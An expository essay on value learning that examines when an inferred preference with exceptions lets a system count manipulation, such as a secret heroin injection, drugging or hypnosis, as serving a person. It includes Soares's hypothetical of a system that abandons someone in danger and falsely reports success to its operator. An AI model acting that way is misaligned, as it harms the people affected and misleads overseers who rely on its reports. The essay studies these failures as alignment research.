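# Defining preference violation when inferred preferences can contain exceptions

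## Preferences, behaviour and what it means to violate a preference

In value learning, a branch of artificial intelligence research, researchers try to build machines that learn what people want, so that programmers do not have to specify it in advance. The evidence is mostly behaviour, such as the route a driver takes or the product a customer buys. The machine estimates a person's preferences from this behaviour and acts to satisfy them, but it may violate them instead. It is hard to say exactly when this has happened, because the estimate depends on behaviour that the machine can change.

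Suppose a system secretly injects someone with heroin. Without the injection, the person would have sat down to a feast. After it, they ask for more heroin. A system that treats requests as evidence of wants can now infer that the person prefers a feast if they haven't been injected and heroin if they have. By that standard, the injection served the person well. This example comes from *Rationality and overriding human preferences*, a 2017 forum post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

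Most people would say the injection plainly violated what this person wanted. Yet the inferred preference fits everything the person does, because it contains an exception for exactly the situation the system brought about. If a system may infer preferences with such exceptions, could anything it does count as violating them? The same question arises in milder cases, such as the software mentioned in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), which shows people manipulative adverts and then treats their purchases as proof that they like the products.

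Their paper formalised the problem. It grew out of Armstrong's 2017 forum posts, including *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, and added proofs and an appendix on what it means for a system to override someone's preferences. Armstrong had already raised a related concern in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), arguing that an agent that learns its values from people can have a motive to manipulate the learning.

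### Why anyone infers preferences from behaviour

A goal stated in a few words leaves out most of what people care about. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a very capable machine told to remove cancerous cells from a human body without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't forbid stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects. Programmers face a smaller version of this problem in ordinary tasks such as driving, the example Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng use in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). It is hard to write down exactly how a driver should trade one aim against another. Soares compares specifying values to recognising cats in a video. Writing the rule by hand is close to impossible, but engineers can train a program on examples, and perhaps they could do something similar for what people value.

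Inverse reinforcement learning is the main method for inferring preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function, which in chess might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the program learns by trial and error how to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward function that explains it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented three algorithms for this, which assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. Even under that assumption, they found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so they used rules of thumb to choose among them.

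Copying people would be simpler for a machine than learning what they care about, but the forum essay *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance, while a system that had learned what people care about could pursue it more capably than they do. A reward function also carries over to situations that nobody has demonstrated. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an example from economics, which has a closely related method. Researchers inferred what Danish car buyers wanted from their behaviour under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then computed how the market would respond to tax rates with almost no precedent in Denmark. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function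 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

A system can do better than a person only where some of the person's choices score badly under the inferred reward function. If every choice scores perfectly, the system can do no better than copy the person. Likewise, pushing someone into a bad choice counts as a violation only if the reward function scores that choice badly.

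### The terms, applied to an evening meal

Suppose a woman eats soup on the five evenings a week when she is rested and biscuits on the two when she is tired.

Her *policy* is a description of what she would do in every situation, including on evenings that never happen and evenings when someone drugs, manipulates or coerces her. No real observer could record all of it, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system has the whole policy, so any remaining uncertainty cannot be due to a lack of data.

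A *reward function* R represents what she wants by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each action in a situation. A *planner* p maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all her rationality, errors and biases. The two form a *compatible pair* when p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy, which means that together they yield exactly what she does.

At least two compatible pairs account for her meals. In one, soup is worth 1 and biscuits 0.4 every evening, but her planner has a flaw. When she is tired, it subtracts 0.7 from the value of anything that needs cooking, so soup seems to be worth only 0.3 and she eats the biscuits. In the other, she plans faultlessly, and biscuits really are the better supper for a tired person.

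| Reward function | Planner | Soup and biscuits, rested | Soup and biscuits, tired | Regret over the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Exaggerates effort when tired | 1 and 0.4 | 1 and 0.4 | 1.2 |
| With an exception for tiredness | Faultless | 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 1 | 0 |

*Regret*, in the last column, is the gap in expected reward between the best available course of action and the one she takes. Under the plain reward function, the best possible week has soup every evening and is worth 7. Her actual week is worth 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.8, so her regret is 1.2. Under the reward function with the exception, her actual week is the best possible one, so her regret is 0.

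More observation will not distinguish the two pairs, because they produce the same policy. One could ask her, but her answer is also part of the policy, and a planner can make mistakes in answering questions as well as in choosing meals. The problem extends beyond soup, since Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. Replacing "when she is tired" with "when the system has injected her" gives the second reward function the same form as the heroin preference.

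### Frustration and override

Now suppose the plain reward function stays fixed, but a system locks the pantry on a rested evening. She still wants soup, tries the door and goes to bed with nothing, which is worth 0. If the system had left the door alone, she would have had 1. This is *frustration*, which occurs when an intervention leaves her with less, by a given reward function, than another action available to the system would have. Her own behaviour is not at fault, since nothing else she could have done with the door locked would have earned more.

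On another evening the system slips an appetite suppressant into her tea. The pantry is open and the soup is on the shelf, but she no longer wants food and leaves it there. Her reward is again 0, but this time she could have got 1. This is *override*, where the person's own behaviour after the intervention serves the given reward function badly. Armstrong's post measures it by regret, the difference between what an ideal planner for the same reward function would get in the situation after the intervention and what the person will actually get. The regret is 0 for the locked pantry and 1 for the suppressant. *Preference violation* covers both frustration and override.

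The suppressant also frustrates her, because withholding it would have left her better off. An override doesn't have to frustrate her. Suppose that on a tired evening the system can either leave her alone, in which case she eats biscuits worth 0.4 to her, or hypnotise her into cooking an omelette worth 0.8. The hypnosis gets her a better meal and lowers her regret from 0.6 to 0.2. Many people would still object to it, and regret alone cannot explain why.

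For cases like this, *Rationality and overriding human preferences* has a second measure, which is whether the behaviour would change if the reward function were different. This distinguishes incompetent behaviour, which still responds to what the person wants, from overridden behaviour, which no longer does. The tired woman is only a poor planner, because she would get up and heat the soup if biscuits were worth only 0.1 to her. Under hypnosis, she would cook the omelette even if she detested eggs.

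Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge another weakness. Their definition has no natural zero, so a system that fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding them, and the formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. In his post, Armstrong accepts the consequence, arguing that a system that knew what people wanted and let them struggle would not be doing its job. It is fair to expect that help from an assistant, but this is much less convincing as a definition of violation, because it puts leaving a person alone in the same class as drugging them.

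### Three questions that are easy to run together

What a system can observe, what a person prefers and whether anyone has violated that preference are three different questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others. In the heroin case, we cannot conclude from the person's request that they want heroin, or from their wanting it that the injection did them no wrong.

Frustration and override define what it means to violate a preference once that preference has been fixed, and both can be stated without observing anybody's behaviour. The injection is a violation under a reward function that ranks the feast above heroin even after the injection, but not under the reward function with the exception. Both verdicts apply the definition correctly, and they differ because they use different reward functions.

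*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* uses a very simple agent to illustrate how hard it is to tell which preference a person has. The agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a button called X, and from then on it presses another. X could stand for coercive brain surgery that forces the agent away from what it wants, a release from tiresome social obligations, or a switch that changes what the agent enjoys. Armstrong gives the agent's complete program, and all three readings fit it. One commenter replied that a retractable pen also changes its behaviour at the press of a button, and nobody asks what the pen prefers. The answer in the thread was that chance considerations sway many human values in the same way, at least the values that people have not examined much.

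*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) raises a broader form of the commenter's doubt. It treats rational choice as a social norm that people learn, and preferences as something that experience and other people keep reshaping. On that view, it is a mistake to look for one fixed reward function behind someone's behaviour. This may well be right about people, but the problem remains, because the injection still seems wrong and anyone who gives up reward functions has to explain in other terms what is wrong with it.

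How much a system can infer about a person's preferences from their behaviour depends heavily on what one assumes about the person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies someone who is still learning to act well. If one assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, their behaviour in general reveals only their favourite action in each situation, not how the other options compare. Stronger assumptions about how the learner makes errors allow an estimate of the whole reward function, with a known margin of error, though the assumption that works best mathematically does not describe real people well. The reward functions that developers learn from people's comparisons of chatbot answers have a similar limit. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such comparisons determine the reward only in part, and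 optimising the learned reward is not the same as measuring anyone's welfare.

Some violations do not show in behaviour. In an example from Soares, an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system abandons the friend somewhere dangerous, reports that all is well and uses what it saved to make the operator's life more pleasant. The operator, who trusts the report, may behave like someone whose wishes have come true. Soares also warns that a system whose goals depend on its model of the operator may rate highly any action that makes the operator's preferences easier to fulfil. Forbidding the system to affect the operator would not solve this, because even asking the operator what they want has some effect on them.

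## How an inferred exception turns a violation into satisfaction

Armstrong's 2017 post assigns numbers to the heroin case, so we can calculate when an exception changes the verdict on the injection and by how much.

### The heroin case in numbers

The person's policy is to take heroin after an injection and the feast otherwise, and Armstrong considers three reward functions that might explain it. The first is pleasure, which assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast. The second is enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people generally endorse as genuine, which assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to the feast. The third, the *twisted reward*, is the inferred preference with its exception. It equals pleasure if the system has injected the person and enjoyment if it has not.

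He combines these with two planners. The rational planner always picks whatever the reward function rates higher. The forced planner does the same as long as there is no injection, but after an injection it picks heroin, whatever the reward function. (The post contains a slip here. It describes the forced planner as fully rational *after* an injection, which contradicts the rest of its definition. Armstrong and Mindermann state the planner correctly in their 2018 paper.)

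Two planners and three reward functions make six pairs:

| Planner | Reward function | Prediction after an injection | Prediction without one | Fits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Rational | Enjoyment | Feast | Feast | No |
| Rational | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
| Forced | Pleasure | Heroin | Heroin | No |
| Forced | Enjoyment | Heroin | Feast | Yes |
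| Forced | Twisted | Heroin | Feast | Yes |

Pleasure fails with both planners, because someone who cared only about pleasure would take heroin without any injection. Enjoyment fails with the rational planner, because a rational person who wanted enjoyment would sit down to the feast even after the injection. The other three pairs fit.

Under enjoyment, injecting the person gives them 0 and leaving them alone gives them 1/2, so the injection is a violation that leaves them 1/2 worse off. Under the twisted reward, the injection leads to heroin worth 1, while leaving the person alone still leads to a feast worth 1/2. Injecting is therefore the best thing the system can do, and leaving the person alone has a regret of 1/2. The person behaves identically in both cases, but the exception in the twisted reward means that the injection no longer counts as a violation.

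Armstrong also mentions a reading not in the table, in which the person wants only pleasure and loses control of their behaviour when nobody injects them. This reading requires a planner that always picks the feast unless there has been an injection. Leaving the person alone is then worth 1/3 and injecting them is worth 1, so leaving them alone has a regret of 2/3. Hardly anyone would believe this reading, but it fits the behaviour as well as the others do, because a suitable planner can make any reward function fit any policy.

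An earlier forum post, *Heroin model*, describes how a system with sensible initial beliefs could end up with the twisted reward. The system either forces heroin on a person or does not, and the person then seeks or avoids heroin, strongly or mildly. The system initially assigns a 45 percent probability to the person strongly disliking heroin and 45 percent to the person mildly disliking it. Even if the remaining 10 percent all went to strongly liking it, the expected value would be −1.15 for forcing heroin on the person and 1.15 for not forcing it, so the system leaves the person alone.

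The system then learns exactly how the person behaves: they seek heroin desperately after a forced dose and avoid it moderately otherwise. Because the system assumes that people are rational, only one of its candidate reward functions can explain both facts, namely that the person strongly likes heroin if the system has forced it on them and mildly dislikes it if not. That reward function assigns 2 to forcing and 1 to not forcing, so the system forces the heroin, treating the person worse than before even though it predicts their behaviour better. More observation would not correct the assumption of rationality, since a complicated enough reward function can make any behaviour look rational.

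### Forced behaviour that happens to fit

The oddest of the three pairs combines the forced planner with the twisted reward. Here the injection takes over the person's behaviour and happens to make them do exactly what their reward function rates highest. Their regret after the injection is therefore 0, as it is for a rational person with the twisted reward.

Armstrong's second measure, whether behaviour would change if the reward function changed, distinguishes these two accounts. If enjoyment replaces the twisted reward, the rational planner switches to the feast after an injection, but the forced planner still picks heroin. By this measure, the injection has taken control of the person in the second account, even though the result suits them.

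The measure is hard to apply, however, because a policy describes what a person would do in every situation they could face, but only with the wants they actually have. What they would do with other wants depends on the planner, and the three accounts differ on the planner. A system that has settled on the rational planner will conclude that the injected person is fully in control.

Control can also be partial. Someone in withdrawal might still put the needle down if a child walked into the room. Armstrong gives no threshold for such cases.

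### The general model

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the heroin case in an appendix to their paper. They make two copies of every state of the person's world and mark each copy "yes" or "no" to show whether the system has intervened. The marker never changes, and it affects only the person's policy.

The system acts once, at the beginning. If it leaves the person alone, they follow their ordinary policy. Otherwise it picks any reward function, which the paper calls *R*ᵃ, and turns the person into a perfect maximiser of it. This manipulation could stand for propaganda, drugs or coercive brain surgery, and the paper sets no limit on how successful it can be.

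Let *R* be a reward function that does not depend on the marker and that the person maximises perfectly when left alone. The twisted reward equals *R* where the marker is no and *R*ᵃ where it is yes. As in the heroin case, three pairs fit: the rational planner with the twisted reward, and the forced planner with either reward function. The rational planner with *R* does not fit, because it predicts that the intervention will not change the person's behaviour.

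To measure the damage, write V(*R*, a) for the expected reward, judged by *R*, of what the person will actually do after the system's action a. The regret of that action is

max_b V(*R*, b) − V(*R*, a),

where b ranges over everything the system could have done. Leaving the person alone has a regret of 0, because they already maximise *R* perfectly. Intervening has a regret equal to the most that anyone could get by *R*, minus what a maximiser of *R*ᵃ gets by *R*. If *R*ᵃ and *R* call for very different behaviour, this can be a lot.

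Under the twisted reward, the intervention is worth as much as a perfect maximiser of *R*ᵃ can get, measured by *R*ᵃ itself, while leaving the person alone is worth the same as before. The exception therefore turns the violation into satisfaction whenever *R*ᵃ, which the system chooses, has a higher maximum than *R*.

On this basis, Armstrong and Mindermann formally define override in Definition 11, which takes a compatible pair of planner and reward function as given and requires high regret in the situation where the system has put the person. An override is a mismatch between the person's behaviour and the reward function, not a change in what they want, since the same pair accounts for their behaviour before and after. We can therefore say that a person begging for heroin still wants the feast. But we have to choose the pair first, and if we choose one with the twisted reward, there is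 no mismatch.

The definition has no natural zero, so leaving someone imperfectly rational also counts as override. Another forum post, *Rationalising humans*, describes a consequence of this. Suppose a system has learned the right reward function and could surgically turn the person into a perfect maximiser of it. The person would then get the maximum possible reward, which is more than their own imperfect planning achieves, so judged by that reward function alone, surgery is better than leaving them as they are.

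Many people would refuse such surgery because they value their identity and their freedom from coercion. *Rationalising humans* leaves open how to express these values in a reward function, a gap that Armstrong and Mindermann admit in their own formalism. A commenter on the post suggested giving a low reward to every course of events in which someone coerces the person, but worried that the system would then search for loopholes in its model of what the person wants.

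Like a twisted reward, a reward function that penalises coercion gives the same meal one value if the system has intervened and another if it has not. A rule against all such exceptions would therefore also exclude the preference not to be coerced.

### Two kinds of regret

Definition 11 concerns regret *within the situation* the system has put the person in, which indicates an override. The formula above instead measures regret *across the options* open to the system, which indicates frustration.

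The two quantities are equal in the appendix's model because the person is perfectly rational when left alone, the intervention changes only the person, and *R* does not depend on the marker. If any of these conditions fails, the quantities can differ, as they do in most of the cases below. The hypnosis case and the first pantry case use the plain reward function of the woman with the soup.

| Case | What the system does | Regret within the situation | Regret across the options |
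|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, judged by enjoyment | Injects | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| | Leaves the person alone | 0 | 0 |
| Heroin, judged by the twisted reward | Injects | 0 | 0 |
| | Leaves the person alone | 0 | 1/2 |
| Locked pantry, rested evening | Locks it | 0 | 1 |
| | Leaves it open | 0 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, tired evening | Hypnotises her | 0.2 | 0 |
| | Leaves her alone | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A system that kept only the regret within the situation low could lock a woman's pantry, because she makes no mistake by going to bed hungry when she cannot reach her food. If it kept only the regret across the options low, it would hypnotise her every evening she was tired. Measuring both would show the problem with locking the pantry, but the system would still favour hypnosis, which gives lower regret on both measures.

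The twisted reward affects the two kinds of regret differently. Within the situation, the person in the heroin case has no regret whatever the system does, because heroin is best after an injection and the feast is best without one, so nothing the system can do to them counts as an override on this measure. Across the options, the person has regret only if the system leaves them alone. A system that checked only for overrides would therefore be indifferent to the injection, while one that tried to maximize the person's reward would give it.

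### Absorption without irrationality

In the heroin case, the intervention changes how the person behaves, and the dispute is about whether the new behaviour expresses what they want. But an inferred exception can turn a violation into satisfaction even when drugs or manipulation haven't called the person's rationality into question. In a different version of the pantry case, this happens although the person is perfectly rational throughout.

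Suppose a feast in the pantry is worth 1/2 to the woman, bread on the kitchen table is worth 1/6, and going without supper is worth 0. She eats the feast if the system leaves the pantry open and the bread if it locks the pantry. She does as well as she can in both situations, but locking the pantry leaves her 1/3 worse off.

Adding 1/2 to the value of everything that can happen after the system locks the pantry makes bread worth 2/3 on a locked evening and going without worth 1/2. She still prefers the bread by 1/6, so the new reward function predicts the same choice as before. It also predicts the same choice on open evenings, because those values haven't changed. But under this function, locking the pantry gets her 2/3 and leaving it open gets her only 1/2, so locking becomes the best thing the system can do for her. Any bonus above 1/3 has this effect.

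Her behaviour shows how she ranks bread against eating nothing when the pantry is locked, and how she ranks the feast against everything else when the pantry is open. It does not show whether she prefers an evening with the pantry locked or one with it open, because the system makes that choice for her.

A commenter on *Heroin model* raised the same point about the heroin. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of everything after the injection leaves the reward function's predictions unchanged, but the system would no longer inject anyone. With Armstrong's numbers, subtracting 1 from the pleasure reward after an injection is enough. Heroin is then worth 0 and the feast −2/3, so the person still takes the heroin, but the system could have got them 1/2 by leaving them alone. The injection may therefore be a violation even under a twisted reward. That depends on whether the whole evening is worth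 more with an injection or without one, which can't be inferred from what the person does after the injection.

The post's author replied that the system was meant to infer this from how hard the person searches for heroin. The commenter asked why a desperate search should be evidence that having heroin is very good, when it could equally be evidence that being without it is very bad, and the author conceded the point. Another reader of *Heroin model* described a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Anyone who has taken it will go to great lengths for the next dose, although they would have been better off never starting.

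Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider an agent who maximises reward plus a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it takes every available action some of the time and better actions more often. Suppose that an observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action a in each situation s, a frequency written π(a|s). The observer can then pick any number v(s) for each situation, and exactly one reward function will make the observed behaviour optimal while giving every situation its chosen value:

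f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability, γ is how much the agent cares about the next step compared with this one, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The number v(s) is the total value, including the bonus, that the agent can expect from situation s onwards. The behaviour determines the first term, but the observer is free to choose v.

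In the pantry example, suppose that λ is 0.1 and that nothing after tonight matters, so γ is 0. On 100 locked evenings, the woman eats the bread 84 times and goes without supper 16 times. Under the formula, the reward for eating the bread is then higher than the reward for going without supper by 0.1 × log(84/16), or about 1/6. The value of the locked evening as a whole, v, appears in both rewards and cancels out of the comparison, so v could be 0 or 1,000.

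Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With *n* situations and *k* actions in each, a reward function has *n* × *k* numbers. The action frequencies in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number for each situation. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the result this way for an observer who watches a single expert.

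This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that it matters only if the reward functions that fit the data lead to different results in the task at hand. A robot that has to choose the woman's supper from whatever is within reach needs only her ranking of the food, and it will choose correctly whatever value it gives to the evening as a whole. A system that decides whether to lock the pantry is choosing between whole evenings, so it needs the missing numbers.

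Skalse and colleagues also describe potential shaping, a standard way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, except for −Φ of the starting situation. The person cannot change where they started, so the additions do not affect their best choice. But if a system picks the starting situation, the additions can change which one looks best for the person. The comparison is safe only if Φ is the same for every situation the system could pick.

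### What she would pay to keep the pantry open

The commenter on *Heroin model* also suggested that the missing information might come from how people act toward the event that triggers the exception. A rational person who can influence that event will try to bring it about when it makes things better for them and prevent it when it makes things worse.

Suppose that the woman can stop the system from locking the pantry by paying a price that is worth 0.1 to her, and that she pays it. If she is rational, an open evening minus the price must be at least as good as a locked evening with its bonus b:

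1/2 − 1/10 ≥ 1/6 + b, so b ≤ 7/30.

The payment rules out every bonus above 7/30, including the bonus of 1/2. A locked evening is now worth at most 2/5 to her, so locking the pantry leaves her at least 0.1 worse off and is a violation again. If she made the payment even though it worked only half the time, the evidence would be stronger, and the largest possible bonus would fall to 2/15. If a dieter made the same payment to have the pantry locked, the bonus would have to be at least 13/30, and locking it would be a service to the dieter.

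Nobody in the heroin case gets such a choice, because the system injects people secretly. The model in Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix also omits it, since the system sets the marker before the person acts and the person can't change it. It would be easy to add a stage at which people could pay to avoid the injection, and most presumably would.

Even then, the limit of 7/30 assumes that the woman cares only about her evening and the price. Suppose the bonus is still 1/2, but refusing to pay is itself unpleasant for her and lowers her reward by 0.3. Refusing then leads to 2/3 − 0.3, or about 0.37, while paying leads to 0.4, so she pays. A system that locks the pantry without offering her a choice spares her the unpleasant refusal and still gets her 2/3 instead of 1/2. The exception again turns the violation into satisfaction, even though she is perfectly rational.

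Watching her in more than one environment can rule this out. Cao and colleagues proved that if the same reward function guides someone's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover it except for a constant that is the same for every situation and so does not affect comparisons between them. Observing the person with two different degrees of concern for the future also works. In the kitchen, one could watch what the woman does when the system will lock the pantry whether she pays or not. If she keeps her money, refusing to pay cannot lower her reward by more than 0.1. Together with her earlier payment, this limits the bonus to 1/3, so locking the pantry can no longer be better for her than leaving it open.

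All of this assumes that she judges locked evenings correctly. Suppose instead that the bonus is 1/2, but a flaw in her planner makes her underrate locked evenings by 0.3 whenever she thinks about them in advance. She then expects a locked evening to be worth about 0.37, so she pays 0.1 to avoid it. On this account the payment is a mistake, and a system that ignored her wishes and locked the pantry would make her better off.

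The second environment does not help here. When paying makes no difference to the lock, a woman with this flaw also keeps her money, because she underrates the locked evening equally whether or not she pays. The flaw is plausible, since people often misjudge how they will feel in situations they have not been in. The payment counts against the exception only if we already assume she knows what a locked evening is worth to her.

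## Why behaviour and simplicity do not rule the exception out

Observing the woman in more situations rules out some exceptions, as does preferring the simplest explanation of what she does. But neither approach rules out the exception in the heroin case, so neither can replace the assumption that she judges locked evenings correctly.

### What more observation can settle

Behaviour can fail to determine a reward function for three reasons. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two of them. One reason is that the choice of units is arbitrary. If someone values four outcomes at 1, 2, 3 and 4, an observer could equally well write 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every value, never changes which action is best in any environment. This doesn't affect judgments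 about violations, because an intervention that leaves the person worse off in one set of units does so in all of them. The bonus for locked evenings is not a change of units, since it raises the value of some outcomes but not others.

Behaviour can also fail to rule out an exception because the observer has seen the person in too few environments. A woman who only chooses between soup and biscuits never reveals how she ranks an omelette. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability and prove that experiments can remove it. If the observer can decide how actions lead to outcomes, as a psychologist does by rearranging a mouse's maze, a few well-chosen environments are enough to recover the reward function up to its units. If the observer must pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one at each step works nearly as well as the best possible selection.

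Both results assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann added a third source of ambiguity, which arises when nobody knows how rational the person is. New environments do not help with this one, because they only tell the observer more about the policy, which the observer in their model already knows in full. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

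Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
Then p(R) = π.

The theorem also applies when the observer chooses the planner first. If that planner produces π from at least one reward function, the observer can pair it with that function. Behaviour therefore places no restriction on the reward function and very little on the planner.

The planner in the proof belongs to someone whose behaviour has nothing to do with what they want, and hardly anyone is like that. But this objection relies on a belief about planners that did not come from observing the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann put the point in terms of probability. To work out how strongly the behaviour supports R, the observer has to add up over all planners:

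P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

The sum can't be calculated until someone assigns each planner p a probability, P(p). They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### What ignorance costs

Even if every reward function is possible, a system might look for a cautious course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. There may be none. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for a robot whose reward signal may be false. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people, treating irrational behaviour as a corrupted version of the behaviour that would serve the person best. Write σ for everything the system does. Then, for every σ,

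max_R Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ max_{σ′, R} Reg(σ′, R).

Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any behaviour under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, which gives 1 − r wherever R gives r. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each of t steps. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals the system could reach under R, and g the total it does reach. Its regret under R is M − g. Under the mirror image it reaches t − g and could have reached t − m, so its regret there is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Picking the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

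Suppose the woman in the kitchen values an open pantry at 1 and a locked one at 0, or the reverse. A system that leaves the pantry open has no regret in one case and a regret of 1 in the other. Deciding by coin toss gives an expected regret of 1/2 in both cases, and no other plan has a better worst case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example, in which an agent does not know which of two states is valuable. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, and it loses half the attainable value either way.

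This worst-case result assumes that the system has ruled out no reward function. It does not predict that a system learning from people will usually do so badly. However, a system loses half of M − m even when it hedges. If it settles on R and maximises it, it loses all of M − m if the mirror image is the true reward function.

The mirror image also reverses every comparison between outcomes. So if locking the pantry rather than leaving it open is a violation under one compatible reward function, leaving it open is the violation under another.

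### The appeal to simplicity

Some of these reward functions look contrived, such as one with an exception that applies only after the system has injected someone. Scientists routinely prefer a simple hypothesis to a contrived one that fits the data equally well. Treating simple hypotheses as more probable is usually enough to overcome results like Theorem 1, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue in the published version of their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), that it does not overcome this one.

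The measure of simplicity here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the digits themselves. The complexity of a planner and a reward function together is the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Preferring simplicity then means halving a pair's probability for every extra bit in that program.

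Three compatible pairs are very short by this measure, and none of them is a sensible account of anybody:

- The *indifferent* planner produces the policy whatever the reward function, and the reward function is 0 everywhere. The woman wants nothing and just happens to eat soup.
- The *greedy* planner picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The woman wants to do exactly what she does.
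- The *anti-greedy* planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 for doing what the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The woman hates everything she does and does it for that reason.

These three pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the pair needs only one more line to become a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy. Each of the three pairs consists of the policy plus a few lines, such as a loop that finds the largest of several numbers. If the woman's policy takes a million bits, every compatible pair takes about a million or more, and these three take a million and perhaps a few hundred.

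Reversing a pair adds even less complexity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the reversed pair yields the same policy and adds only two minus signs. Sensible pairs can be reversed too. Suppose soup is worth 1 to the woman, biscuits 0.4 and eating nothing 0, and her planner exaggerates effort when she is tired. The reversed account values soup at −1, biscuits at −0.4 and eating nothing at 0, and its planner steers her towards what is worst for her. A system that believed the reversed account would lock the pantry on a rested evening, because that account ranks going to bed hungry above eating soup. Simplicity cannot distinguish the two accounts, even though neither contains an exception.

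The three short pairs lead to odd verdicts on violation:

| Planner | Reward for each thing she does | Regret within the situation | Regret across the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 1 per action | 0 |

Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, nothing a system does to her can be a violation. If the system injects her with heroin and she asks for more, her policy prescribes asking, so asking scores 0 under the indifferent pair and 1 under the greedy pair, like everything else she does. The greedy pair takes the exception to its limit, with a separate exception for every situation she could be in. Unlike the twisted reward, neither pair gives a system any reason to inject her, because an evening without the injection scores the same.

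Under the anti-greedy pair, she acts against her reward function at every step, so every situation counts as an override, even when the system leaves her alone. (A footnote in the paper gives the regret as −1 per step, but by the paper's definition it is +1.) No intervention frustrates her, because she would have scored −1 per action anyway. This assumes that she takes the same number of actions whatever the system does. Otherwise, a system maximising the greedy pair's reward would try to make her act more, and one maximising the anti-greedy pair's reward would try to stop her from acting.

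Discarding these three pairs would still leave many others. A commenter on Armstrong's original post described going into the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich with it, and argued that this was enough to discard a reward function on which the person would rather have stabbed themselves. Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but he worried about the number of others, many of them simpler than the reasonable one. For instance, one can divide all situations into two groups by some simple rule, then use the indifferent pair in one group and the greedy pair in the other.

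### Idle exceptions and explanatory ones

These results concern whole pairs, while an objection to a contrived exception is narrower. Whether that objection succeeds depends on whether the exception explains anything, a distinction Armstrong and Mindermann do not draw.

The bonus of 1/2 for locked evenings is *idle*, because the woman eats the bread on those evenings whether or not her reward function includes the bonus. The clause "if the system has locked the pantry, add 1/2" therefore makes the reward function longer without improving any prediction. Simplicity does count against such exceptions. If the clause takes 20 bits, the reward function without it is about a million times more probable. A clause that subtracts 1/2 is about as long, so the two roughly cancel when a system averages over all the reward functions she might have. The drawback is that the same reasoning applies to a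 dieter who would be glad of the lock but never gets a chance to show it.

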